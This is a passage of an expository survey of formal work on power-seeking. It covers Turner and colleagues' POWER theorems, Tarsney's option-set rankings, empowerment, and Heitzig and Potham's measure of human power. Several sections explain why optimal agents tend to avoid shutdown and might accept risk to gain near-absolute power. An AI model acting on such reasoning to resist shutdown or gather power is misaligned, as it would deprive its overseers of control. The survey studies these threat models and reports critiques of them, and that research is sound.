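Under Proposition 6.6, a state s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate, if F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated part of F(s′). If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse comparison fails at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, lower right therefore ranks above lower left, and both rank above shutdown.

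Those comparisons are only pairwise. Most members of an orbit may rank lower left above shutdown, and most may rank lower right above lower left, but it doesn't follow that most members do both, because the two majorities may contain different members.

Proposition 6.9 compares actions, and it is the result behind the claim that agents tend to keep their options open. Suppose the distributions available after action a contain a copy of those available after action b. Then:

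- If the agent can never return to its current state after taking b, action a leads to at least as much POWER as b for most distributions.
- If the agent can't get from its current state to any of the states that lie beyond a and b except by taking a or b (or an equivalent action) there, then a is at least as likely as b to be optimal for most distributions.

Both hold at every discount rate, and the reverse statements fail if *a* offers a non-dominated option missing from the copy. In the eight-state example, all of this holds for going right compared with going left, since the agent can do everything in the right room that it can in the left, and can also rest in the upper state.

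The requirement in the second bullet rules out shortcuts. If a third action led from the start to the right room without passing through the hall, swapping the two rooms' rewards might turn a reward function for which going left is best into one for which the shortcut is best. Reward functions that favor left could then no longer all be paired with ones that favor right. Shutdown doesn't cause this problem, because it shares no states with the two rooms and swapping their rewards doesn't change its value.

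The proposition can be applied to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately strictly reduces what the robot can do, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to do this. In the AXRP interview, however, Turner calls the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement", because one part of the environment has to fit exactly inside another.

### Agents that care about the long run

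Exact copies are easier to find if we compare only the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. From the start of the eight-state example, the agent can reach six such long-run distributions. It can rest in shutdown, lower left, upper right or lower right, or it can alternate between states in either room. A policy is average-optimal if it leads to the long-run distribution with the highest average reward, however long it takes to get there.

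Theorem 6.13 concerns two sets of long-run distributions, one of which contains a copy of the other. If neither set shares any states with the non-dominated distributions outside them, then for most distributions over reward functions, ending up in the larger set is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up in the smaller one. Environments with repeated parts often meet this condition. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run distributions divide into three matching groups.

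Corollary 6.14 is the simplest result to apply. Suppose the agent can reach at least two states in which it can rest, and let x be one of them. For most distributions over reward functions, ending up somewhere other than x is at least as likely to be average-optimal as resting in x. If the agent can also reach a third resting state, the reverse statement is false. This is true of the robot, which can rest in shutdown, at the dock or at the depot.

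The corollary restricts only where agents end up, so it allows a robot to idle in the center of a room for a while on its way elsewhere. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so one that will end up anywhere else must never enter it. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but allow any reward function in place of its scoring. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game stays on a "game over" screen forever. Going in other directions can lead to thousands of long-run outcomes, including endless loops through a level and the final screens of later levels. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to go left, even though most reward functions look nothing like the Pac-Man score.

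In the AXRP interview, Turner uses the same swap to explain this. If an agent likes being eaten by this ghost, and the reward for that ending is swapped with the reward for dying on level 53, the agent now has to survive until level 53. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen, with no score on it. Turner answered that average-optimal agents would then have no particular tendency to stay alive. Average reward ignores everything before the end, so every path would be equally good for the agent. Filan objected that this makes such far-sighted agents a poor model of how smart agents would behave. Turner agreed and said that in that situation he would use a high discount rate below 1, so that the play before the end still counts.

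*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* includes a smaller example from tic-tac-toe. In one position, five of the agent's moves end the game, and a sixth continues it, leaving five other final boards possible. If the final boards' rewards are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution and the agent is patient, each of the ten boards has a 10% chance of being the best. Continuing the game is therefore optimal 50% of the time, and each game-ending move is optimal 10% of the time.

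### When seeking power is a detour

Optimal policies need not seek POWER, even though POWER averages the results of optimal policies. Turner and colleagues show this with an environment in which an agent can go north or northeast. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast leads to a state with POWER 2/3. But going north has only a 1/3 chance of being optimal, compared with 2/3 for going northeast.

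Three resting states are enough to produce these figures. Suppose the agent can rest in the northern state or continue from there to the northeastern one, which gives access to two other resting states. From the north it can reach all three, which gives the 3/4. But the northern state is the best for only a third of reward functions. For the other two thirds, the agent does better by going directly northeast.

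The AXRP interview also illustrates this with someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one, and who could spend a moment upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade would add a little power, but almost everyone wants to go somewhere the teleporter already reaches, so they should go there without upgrading it.

The two measures can rank actions differently because they use optimal value in different ways. POWER is a mean, so an action can score well by doing much better for a few goals. The chance that an action is optimal depends on how many goals it is best for, and Turner and colleagues liken it to a median.

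The conflict disappears at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run possibilities and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set tends both to seek POWER and to be average-optimal. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be fairly common where actions are irreversible. The choice between shutting down and staying on is a fork, but the choice to upgrade a teleporter is not, because every place an agent can reach with the upgrade, except the last one, can also be reached without it.

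What counts as a fork also depends on what the agent can already do. Someone who has to reach a random spot on Earth as fast as possible should probably start by driving to the nearest airport. Turner points out in a companion post that this isn't true for someone with a private jet that can fly anywhere from home.

### The limits that the authors state

The theorems cover finite environments that the agent observes completely, as in Pac-Man, but in most real tasks much of the situation is hidden. They also assume optimal policies, and learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold in such cases but leave the proof to future work. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the argument to many decision rules that are not optimal.

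Irregular randomness may also prevent the theorems from applying. If an action succeeds with probability 0.9 in one room and its match in another room succeeds with probability 0.8999, neither room contains an exact copy of the other. Turner says in the AXRP interview that he suspects a slightly weaker conclusion would still hold. That seems plausible, since a small change in the probabilities changes optimal values only slightly, but the 2021 paper has no theorem for near-copies.

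Counting relabelings also gives every version of a reward function the same weight, whereas designers try to choose good ones. The count of four in six therefore doesn't mean that a real robot has a two-thirds chance of resisting shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit are likelier than others, but they respond that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is a claim about how people write reward functions, which the mathematics doesn't address.

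Turner and colleagues also don't establish that an agent with more POWER leaves less for others. Their model contains a single agent, and they only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. In a review posted under *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the researcher John Wentworth argues that the model is badly suited to that question because each state is one undivided description of the whole world. The model therefore has no resources, no parts that one agent controls and another doesn't, and no way to change one part of the world without changing the rest. In a strategy game, he observes, units and buildings come and go, and a player's long-term prospects depend mainly on a few resource counts. He would look for instrumental convergence in that kind of structure, where a few things nearby determine what an agent can affect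 far away. Turner accepted the criticism but also saw value in a definition of POWER that doesn't depend on how one divides the world into parts.

The paper concludes that its results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Turner said in the AXRP interview that the paper alone should not greatly change anyone's estimate of the risk from real AI systems. In May 2023 he added a note to his companion post, saying that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

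## Options as sets of lotteries: Tarsney's account

The theorems of Turner and colleagues cover agents that collect a discounted reward at every state they visit. Bostrom's claim about instrumental convergence covers a wide range of goals and situations, so a theorem about one kind of goal in one kind of environment can only partly support it. Tarsney makes this criticism of several earlier results. For example, in 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumed that the agent's world consists of separate regions among which it allocates resources, with fixed rules for how each region develops.

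Tarsney's own framework assumes less, since it allows any finite decision tree and any utilities for the outcomes. It requires at least three outcomes, and because their number is finite, he can rescale every utility function to lie between 0 and 1. The paper is a preprint, which Tarsney (2025) listed as under review in his August CV.

### Agents with randomly generated goals

To model an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal, Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random. He doesn't choose a particular probability distribution for the draw, but he requires it to meet three conditions:

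- It is symmetric. Rearranging the same utilities among the outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely. For the parcel, (1, 0.4, 0) must be exactly as likely as (0, 1, 0.4).
- It is regular. Every region of the space of utility functions has some probability, however small, so the observer rules nothing out in advance.
- It is almost surely non-uniform. The probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero, because an agent with such a utility function would have no goal to pursue.

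Many distributions qualify. One draws each outcome's utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Under another, 99% of agents each care almost exclusively about one outcome, with every outcome equally likely to be the one, and the remaining 1% have utilities drawn from the first distribution. A "random agent" maximizes expected utility for a utility function drawn from some such distribution and breaks ties at random.

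A symmetric distribution is the only member of its orbit, so Tarsney can ask directly how likely an agent is to choose one action over another. Turner and colleagues instead count how many members of an orbit favor each action.

In this framework, an instrumental goal is a ranking of positions that an agent's choices tend to follow. Suppose a random agent has exactly two actions, one leading to a higher-ranked position than the other. The ranking is:

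- weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one;
- strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position;
- absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

The same must be true under every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney proposes four rankings by power, all based on the idea that a more powerful agent can bring about a wider range of lotteries. (He calls the relabeled versions "permuted".)

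| Relation | X confers more power than Y if | Strongest convergence Tarsney claims |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X's option set contains all of Y's and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Y's option set lies in the interior of X's | Absolute |
| Relabeled inclusion | X's option set contains all of a relabeled copy of Y's and more | Weak |
| Relabeled interiority | A relabeled copy of Y's option set lies in the interior of X's | Strict |

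### Inclusion and interiority

Suppose the delivery robot must first choose between two depots. From the first, it can take route A or route B. From the second, it can also take route D, which runs through the freight yard and has the lottery (0.9, 0, 0.1). The second depot gives the robot more power by inclusion. No agent does worse there, because every option at the first depot is also available at the second.

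Because the second depot's hull is larger, the second depot is strictly better under some utility function. The same is true under all sufficiently similar utility functions, and by regularity this neighborhood has positive probability. Let q be the probability that a random agent strictly prefers the second depot. All other agents are indifferent and pick either depot with equal probability, so a random agent chooses the second depot with probability q + (1 − q)/2, which is more than half because q is positive.

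The size of the difference depends on the distribution. With independent uniform utilities, half of all agents prefer D to A, namely those who value "late" less than the average of "on time" and "lost". A tenth of that half like B even better than D, which leaves q = 0.45. The second depot therefore attracts 72.5% of random agents. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future research, since they require an assumption about the distribution that ignorance alone doesn't justify.

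Interiority is more demanding. A lottery is in the interior of an option set if the set also includes every lottery close to it. Suppose position Y offers only the lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and position X offers every lottery within a short distance of it. Unless the agent likes all outcomes equally, it can do better at X by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. For example, shifting 0.01 from an outcome with utility 0.2 to one with utility 0.7 raises its expected utility by 0.005. If Y offers many lotteries, the same argument applies to the one the agent likes best. A random agent has probability zero of liking all outcomes equally, so it chooses X with probability 1.

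No position can surpass the first depot in this way, because its lotteries lie on the edge of the triangle and no option set can extend past that edge. An agent that cares only about not losing the parcel already has the best possible result at that depot, so extra options would not help it.

Both results also have implications for how much risk agents will accept. Suppose that trying to reach X carries a probability p of some bad outcome, while Y is available without risk. If X is worth 0.8 to the agent, Y 0.6 and the bad outcome 0, the agent takes the risk whenever (1 − p) × 0.8 is more than 0.6, or when p is below 0.25. If X exceeds Y by interiority, every agent with a non-uniform utility function will accept a small enough risk of this kind. If X exceeds Y only by inclusion, only some agents will accept such a risk, but no agent will take any risk to get Y instead of X.

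### Survival, information and resources

Several goals on Bostrom's and Omohundro's lists can count as ways of enlarging an option set. Survival is the simplest. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so its option set contains only one lottery. Tarsney assumes that a surviving agent could obtain the same lottery by doing nothing. If it can also do anything that changes the probabilities, survival ranks above destruction by inclusion. Survival usually ranks higher by interiority too, unless the lottery that follows destruction lies on the boundary of the survivor's option set. For example, if destroying the robot guarantees that the parcel is lost, the lottery is (0, 0, 1), a corner of the triangle. A robot that wants the parcel lost then gains nothing by surviving.

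The idealization is that an agent that survives but stays idle has the same effect on the world as one that is destroyed. This can be false, for example if the delivery company replaces a wrecked robot with a faster one but leaves an idle robot in service. Wrecking the robot then leads to a lottery that it may be unable to produce while intact, so a robot that wants the parcel delivered on time might do better by driving into the river.

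Information enlarges the option set by letting the agent adapt its actions to what it learns. Route A crosses a drawbridge that is down with probability 0.8. If the robot can phone the bridge keeper before setting out, it can take A when the bridge is down and B when it is up. The parcel then arrives on time with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 on route A without the call. The robot can also do the reverse, which lowers the probability of arriving on time to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 on route B. The robot keeps its old lotteries, because it can ignore the answer, so the call extends its option set at both ends.

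In this case the call must be free, and making it must not affect the routes. If the call takes a minute and that makes some deliveries late, some of the old lotteries are no longer available. With that idealization, the result is close to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximizer. Tarsney also counts improvements in an agent's reasoning as information, since they let the agent learn more from evidence it already has.

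Money, energy and computing power might expand an option set in every direction, which would make acquiring them an example of interiority. Tarsney considers this connection weaker, because it depends on the assumption that such resources help with every goal.

Real choices seldom fit either relation exactly, since most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney argues that a result about an idealized case can still be informative. For example, we can learn something from Good's theorem about when to gather information, even though information is almost never free. However, a ranking that covers more cases would help in predicting behavior.

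### Relabeling the outcomes

If one robot can make sure the parcel is on time and another can make sure it is late, neither option set contains the other. An observer who doesn't know which result an agent wants has no reason to call either robot more powerful. Tarsney's other two relations therefore let us relabel the outcomes in one option set before comparing it with the other.

The proof of weak convergence pairs agents much as Turner and colleagues pair reward functions. Suppose that swapping "on time" and "late" in Y's lotteries turns them into a subset of X's. By symmetry, a random agent is equally likely to prefer Y's set or the swapped set. X offers every lottery in the swapped set, so the agent is at least as likely to choose X as Y.

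Tarsney states this result for any relabeling, but the argument works only for relabelings that restore the original when applied twice. Turner and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of a copy.

A rotation of three outcomes shows why it matters. Moving each probability in (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) one place to the right, and the last one to the front, gives (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Each lottery is a relabeling of the other, so weak convergence would require random agents to choose them equally often. Now consider agents that care about only one outcome:

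| The agent cares only about | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives it | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) gives it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.6 | 0.1 | First |
| Late | 0.3 | 0.6 | Second |
| Lost | 0.1 | 0.3 | Second |

The second lottery wins two times in three. A distribution in which 99% of agents are very close to these types meets all three of Tarsney's conditions, so weak convergence fails. Expanding the first lottery into a small triangle of lotteries doesn't change any of the three choices, so the claim about relabeled interiority fails too. If we allow only relabelings that undo themselves when applied twice, both of Tarsney's proofs work, and the rest of his account is unaffected.

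Even with a swap, relabeled inclusion isn't strictly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up leads to the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down leads to a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so the lower position has more power by relabeled inclusion. But the third outcome has a probability of 1/6 whatever the agent does, so the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it has the opposite preference. Those preferences are equally likely, so the agent is equally likely to go up or down. The extra lottery makes the second outcome more probable, which benefits only agents that would go down anyway.

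### Relabeled interiority

An option set that extends in every direction around the relabeled copy can break such a tie. Suppose that Y offers only (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and that X offers a small triangle of lotteries with these corners:

(0.24, 0.58, 0.18), (0.18, 0.64, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.58, 0.24)

The center of the triangle is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which is Y's lottery with the first two probabilities swapped. If the center were the only alternative, the agent would choose Y's lottery whenever it preferred the first outcome to the second, which happens half the time.

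Every agent can do better elsewhere in the triangle than at its center, and this leads some agents that would otherwise have chosen Y to choose X. For example, an agent with utilities of 0.5, 0.48 and 1 for the three outcomes slightly prefers the first to the second but mostly cares about the third. Its expected utility is 0.596 from Y's lottery, 0.588 from the center of the triangle and 0.6084 from the third corner, so it chooses X. No agents switch from X to Y, and agents choose X more than half the time.

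X's advantage is small in this case. With independent uniform utilities, about 52.5% of agents choose X. Convergence is also only partial, since an agent that cares only about the first outcome gets 0.6 from Y and at most 0.24 from X.

The general proof constructs agents like the one in the example. If Y's option set differs from its swapped version, some utility functions favor Y's set and others favor the swapped version. Gradually blending a function of the first kind into one of the second produces, at some point, a function that values the two sets equally. Under that function, X is strictly better than both, because it surrounds the swapped version. X therefore remains the best choice for some agents with nearby utility functions that slightly prefer Y's set to the swapped version, and regularity gives those agents a positive probability.

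Tarsney illustrates the failure of absolute convergence with an agent that can choose either of two outcomes for certain or a 50/50 lottery over two others. The first option set is a line segment, which has no interior when there are four outcomes, so relabeled interiority doesn't apply to it. The three-outcome case shows that his claim is still correct.

### Why power can't rank every pair of positions

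All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves this is unavoidable, because no complete ranking of decision trees can be weakly convergent and also strictly convergent wherever it puts one position above another.

With three outcomes, the proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the second, the agent can give any one outcome a probability of 3/5, which leaves the other two with 1/5 each.

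| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Favoring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: utilities 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Demanding: utilities 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent can guarantee a good result by ruling out the one outcome it dislikes. Ruling out an outcome gives the demanding agent even odds at best, so it would rather favor the one outcome it wants.

We can place every other agent on the same scale by setting its best outcome to 1, its worst to 0 and its middle one to m. Ruling out the worst outcome is worth (1 + m)/2, and favoring the best is worth 3/5 + m/5. An agent therefore prefers to rule out the worst outcome if m is above 1/3, prefers to favor the best if m is below 1/3, and is indifferent if m is exactly 1/3.

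Tarsney's conditions barely constrain m. A symmetric distribution favors no outcome over another, but it can consist almost entirely of easily pleased agents or almost entirely of demanding ones. Adding a few agents of every other kind makes it regular. A random agent from the first population almost certainly chooses the position where it can rule out an outcome, and one from the second almost certainly chooses the other position. If a complete ranking puts one position above the other, one of these populations contradicts it. If it ranks them as equal, both do, because a random agent would have to choose each position exactly half the time.

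Numerical measures of power have the same problem. One that Tarsney considers is the highest probability the agent can give an event, averaged over all events, where an event is any set of outcomes. There are three outcomes in our two positions, so there are eight events, counting the empty set and the full set. The average is 0.6875 for ruling out and 0.65 for favoring, so the measure ranks ruling out higher, but demanding agents choose favoring.

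This measure equals the average best value across agents that assign 1 to every outcome in some set and 0 to the rest, with each set equally likely. It therefore contains an assumption about how common each type of agent is. POWER also gives every state a number, but the modeler must first supply a distribution over reward functions. Once we fix a distribution in Tarsney's setting, we can also calculate the probability of each choice. If utilities are independent and uniform, m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and two thirds of agents choose to rule out an outcome.

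Agents can differ in more ways when there are more outcomes. An agent that finds most outcomes about equally good and a few much better or worse will want control over those few, whereas one that finds half of them good and half bad will mainly want to make sure it gets a good one. To predict which position an agent will choose, we may therefore need to know something about the process that produced its goals.

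### Near-absolute power

Prediction is easier when one position gives the agent almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If an agent with absolute power can also randomize, its option set is the whole triangle of lotteries. This set strictly contains the option set of every other position, so no position is better for any agent.

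Absolute power doesn't rank above every other position by interiority. In the last example, an agent that can rule out any outcome can already make certain that its parcel isn't lost. If that is all the agent wants, absolute power adds nothing. Absolute power ranks higher only when the alternative offers no such certainty, as when the agent can merely favor an outcome.

Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney argues that having almost as much would be almost as attractive. Suppose an agent can give any outcome a probability of 0.98, leaving 0.01 for each of the other two. This is worth 0.98 + 0.01m. For every agent, that is more than favoring an outcome is worth. It is also more than ruling out an outcome is worth when m is below 48/49, or about 0.98. With independent uniform utilities, roughly 98% of agents would therefore prefer near-absolute power to the ability to rule out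 an outcome.

The remaining agents show that what counts as "near" depends on the distribution. In a population where almost everyone is easily pleased, most agents might still prefer to rule out an outcome, because doing so raises their value from 0.99 to nearly 1. These agents wouldn't choose near-absolute power, even though they would lose very little by choosing it.

The attraction also depends on what the agent would have otherwise and what it risks. Suppose an agent that can favor one outcome could gamble that position for absolute power, and would get its worst outcome if it failed. A demanding agent, whose position is worth 0.6, would accept up to a 40% chance of failure, while an easily pleased agent, whose position is worth 0.8, would accept up to 20%. If the easily pleased agent could already rule out an outcome, it would accept no risk.

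Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict future AI systems' behavior fairly well, despite the gaps in the rankings, if those systems have a good chance of near-absolute power. If they instead live among many other powerful agents, as people do, the theorems may predict little, because seeking power is then risky and closes off some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. He adds that precise probabilities matter less for deciding whether to worry, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming enough. He would most like to know how often agents would seek power when success is unlikely and failure has bad consequences for them.

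### Is power useful by definition?

One might object that the results are trivial. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which also draws an agent's desires at random, points out that some definitions make it a tautology that power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then having more of it helps you by definition. Gallow says that birthday candles that cost nothing are useful in the same sense, but that nobody should infer from this that superintelligent machines will wield them.

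Tarsney replies that this definition refers to the agent's own ends, whereas inclusion and interiority don't. We can check whether one option set contains another without knowing what the agent wants. He concedes that his first two propositions are elementary but thinks they are useful because they imply that agents may give something up to gain power and because they cover survival and information.

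The reply answers the charge of tautology. For inclusion, though, the theorem adds little to the observation that a larger set can't have a lower maximum. The results about relabeled relations are less obvious. The rotation example shows that a plausible version of the claim is false, and the incompleteness result rules out a kind of ranking one might have expected to exist.

Gallow also doubts that a larger menu is always worth having. Choosing from it takes longer, and other people may resent someone with more options than they have. Tarsney's framework can represent these drawbacks only as differences between outcomes. If "on time after a long deliberation" is a separate outcome from "on time", the larger menu doesn't contain everything on the smaller one, so the two can't be ranked by inclusion.

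Gallow also remarks that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take. In a decision tree, every outcome on the path to a fortune includes those years of work. The outcomes in which he keeps his free time lie on another branch, so neither option set contains the other. Gallow's counterexamples therefore don't refute the theorems, because the theorems don't apply to them. This limits what we can learn from the theorems about agents who must give something up to acquire power.

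Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related complaint about POWER. He writes that agents would unsurprisingly seek to be better placed to achieve their goals, whether they want to save the whales or drink green tea. To conclude that an agent would disempower humanity, we would also need to know what its goals are and what it would count as satisfying them. Tarsney doesn't supply that information. He says that he has given no argument for treating the goals of actual AI systems as randomly generated, and that such systems might have values that make them averse to seeking power.

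## Options as what a limited agent can attain

A person stands in front of two doors, one to the garden and one to the cellar, but she doesn't know which is which. One policy would take her to the garden for certain and another to the cellar, so both outcomes are reachable in principle. But whichever she wants, she has to guess, and she gets there only half the time.

A decision tree like Tarsney's can represent her ignorance by placing a chance node behind each door. Both doors then lead to the lottery (0.5, 0.5), which becomes her whole option set. This works when the modeler can assign a probability to the missing fact. It works less well for someone who has all the facts but misjudges them, because the option set includes the result of every strategy, even those that person would never think of. A stricter view counts an option only to the extent that the agent would reach it if it wanted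 to, given its knowledge, its skill and the other agents around it.

### Policies the agent knows about

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They respond with a second version of POWER. It uses a function that returns roughly the best policy the agent knows about for each reward function and discount rate, and it averages the value of those policies. Ordinary POWER is the special case in which those policies are all optimal.

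They apply this to the agent with the enormous number of actions, which can reach two final states on the left and three on the right, two of them only through a single rare action each. Rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its final state. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2 at the start. Once it has learned everything except the two rare actions, it picks the best of three final states and scores 3/4. With full knowledge, it picks the best of five and scores 5/6.

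Until the agent finds the rare actions, it knows of two final states on the left and one on the right, so going left is worth 2/3 and going right is worth 1/2. After it finds them, going right is worth 3/4.

On this view, each goal corresponds to one distribution, the one the agent would bring about if it had that goal. The best-value formula no longer applies. Extra options can also leave an agent that makes mistakes worse off, because they give it more ways to go wrong.

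### Empowerment

Empowerment is another measure of what an agent can bring about, based on information theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as an alternative to utility functions, which researchers have to design and adjust case by case. They treat the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and its later sensor readings as the output, and define empowerment as the channel's capacity. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, describes it as quantifying how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world".

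To calculate it, imagine an observer who sees only the result and tries to work out which action the agent took. The standard measure of uncertainty about a result is its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain result has 0. The information that the result carries about the action is the entropy of the result minus the average entropy that remains once the action is known. This depends on how often the agent takes each action, and empowerment is the largest value that any choice of frequencies gives:

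empowerment = the maximum of [H(result) − H(result given action)] over all action frequencies

If every action has a guaranteed result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can reach and distinguish, so four destinations give 2 bits. The delivery robot with routes A and B has only about 0.07 bits, because knowing whether the parcel is on time barely helps identify which route the robot took. Like the best value in an option set, channel capacity depends only on the convex hull of the available distributions, so route C and the coin toss don't increase it.

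Empowerment also depends on whose probabilities define the channel. In the two-door example, someone who knows the building would calculate 1 bit for the person, since each door leads with certainty to a different result. Under her own beliefs, both doors have the same even odds, so her empowerment is 0.

Turner and colleagues find some of empowerment's results unintuitive. They first object that the modeler has to choose how many steps ahead to look, and that empowerment may never converge as that number grows. For example, suppose a robot can leave its dock for either of two streets but must return to the dock on the next step. From the dock, its empowerment is 1 bit over an odd number of steps and zero over an even number. By contrast, with uniform rewards, its POWER approaches 0.583 as the robot becomes more patient.

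They also describe two positions that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives more control over what happens along the way. Suppose a visitor to one town chooses between two shops and then freely between two cafés, while in another town each shop leads to only one café. In both towns the visitor can reach either of two shops in one step and either of two cafés in two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit at each horizon. But the first town allows four trips and the second only two. With uniform rewards that count equally at both stops, the best trip is worth 1.33 on average in the first town and 1.23 in the second.

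The second complaint applies only to empowerment over single states. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring information about whole trajectories might fix such cases, but they still prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because it is defined through optimal value.

### A measure built from goals

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham object to empowerment for a different reason. It doesn't measure how well anyone can attain a goal. The action frequencies that maximize it are usually close to random and are no use as a plan.

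Heitzig and Potham want a measure of human power that an AI system could be built to protect and increase. The options they measure are therefore a person's, and the AI system that measures them, which they call the robot, does not know what that person wants. They proposed a first version of the measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived more of it from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

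The calculation has four steps:

1. List the goals the person might have. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which she is in the garden.
2. For each goal, predict how she would behave if she had it. The prediction can allow for habits, mistakes and false beliefs.
3. Work out her attainment of each goal, C. It is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if everything has ended without it. Otherwise, it is a discount factor times the average attainment at the next step. A goal that she is certain to reach in three steps has an attainment of 0.9³ = 0.729 if the factor is 0.9.
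4. Raise each attainment to a power ζ (zeta), add up the results and take the logarithm:

power = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over all her possible goals

A person who can attain any one of k goals immediately and with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, the same as her empowerment. The two measures differ when she makes mistakes. The Boltzmann model, a common model of imperfect choice, makes the chance of picking an option proportional to e^(βv), where v is the option's value to her and β measures her accuracy. If β = 3 and the option she wants is worth 1 more to her than each of the others, she is about 20 times as likely to pick it as any particular other option.

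Suppose each option on a menu is certain to lead to a different outcome, and ζ is 2. A menu of 4 options gives her 1.60 bits of power, since she gets what she wants 87% of the time. A menu of 19 gives her 2.40 bits, though her success rate falls to 53%. A menu of 100 lowers her success rate to 17% and her power to 1.51 bits, less than the menu of 4. Heitzig and Potham prove that her power in this model peaks at a menu length of about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which here is 19. A system that maximized her empowerment would keep adding options, because empowerment grows with the number of outcomes whether or not she can find the one she wants.

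### Where the formula comes from

The first set of axioms requires attainment to depend only on how likely each course of events is. Attainment must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, 1 when the goal holds and less than 1 otherwise. It must also be a continuous function of the distribution of attainment at the next step, and comparisons of such distributions must satisfy the independence axiom from expected utility theory. Heitzig and Potham use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to prove that attainment must be some increasing function of an average. The axioms don't determine the function or exactly what to average, so Heitzig and Potham choose a discounted probability because it is the simplest form that works.

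The second set concerns how to combine attainments into one number, and these axioms determine everything except the exponent and the unit:

| Requirement | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Only the levels of attainment matter, not which goals have them; higher attainment means more power; a goal that two positions serve equally well doesn't affect how they compare; unreachable goals add nothing | Power is an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal |
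| Shifting attainment from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | Each term grows faster than attainment does |
| Scaling down all attainments by the same factor doesn't change which position ranks higher | Each term is attainment raised to a power above 1 |
| The powers from two unrelated situations add up | Power is the logarithm of the sum |

The last row works because probabilities of unrelated events multiply. Someone who attains one goal with probability 0.8 and an unrelated one with probability 0.5 attains both with probability 0.4. The sum over all pairs of goals is therefore the product of the two separate sums, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum. Heitzig and Potham still called the choice of a logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" in the 2025 paper.

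The second row, which is the most debatable, expresses a preference for reliability. For example, a choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses that together have four possible outcomes. With an exponent of 1, both sums equal 2, so the choices tie. With an exponent of 2, the certain outcomes still sum to 2 (1 bit), but the coin tosses sum to 4 × ¼ = 1 (0 bits).

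Any exponent ζ above 1 satisfies the axioms. To choose one, Heitzig and Potham consider a person facing k possible outcomes. If she can bring about any of them for certain, she has log₂ k bits of power. If all k are equally likely whatever she does, she has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits. They see her as all-powerful and nature as powerless in the first case, and the reverse in the second, so they would like the two scores to be equally far from zero, which requires ζ = 2. That choice also makes the measure closely related to collision entropy, a standard quantity. These arguments from symmetry and convenience carry less weight than the axioms.

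### One choice under three measures

Suppose a person has two actions, each aimed at a different outcome, and each action produces its intended outcome 75% of the time. For simplicity, there is no discounting, and the two outcomes are the only goals considered.

- Empowerment: if she uses both actions equally often, the result has an entropy of 1 bit. Once we know her action, 0.811 bits of uncertainty remain, which leaves 0.189 bits.
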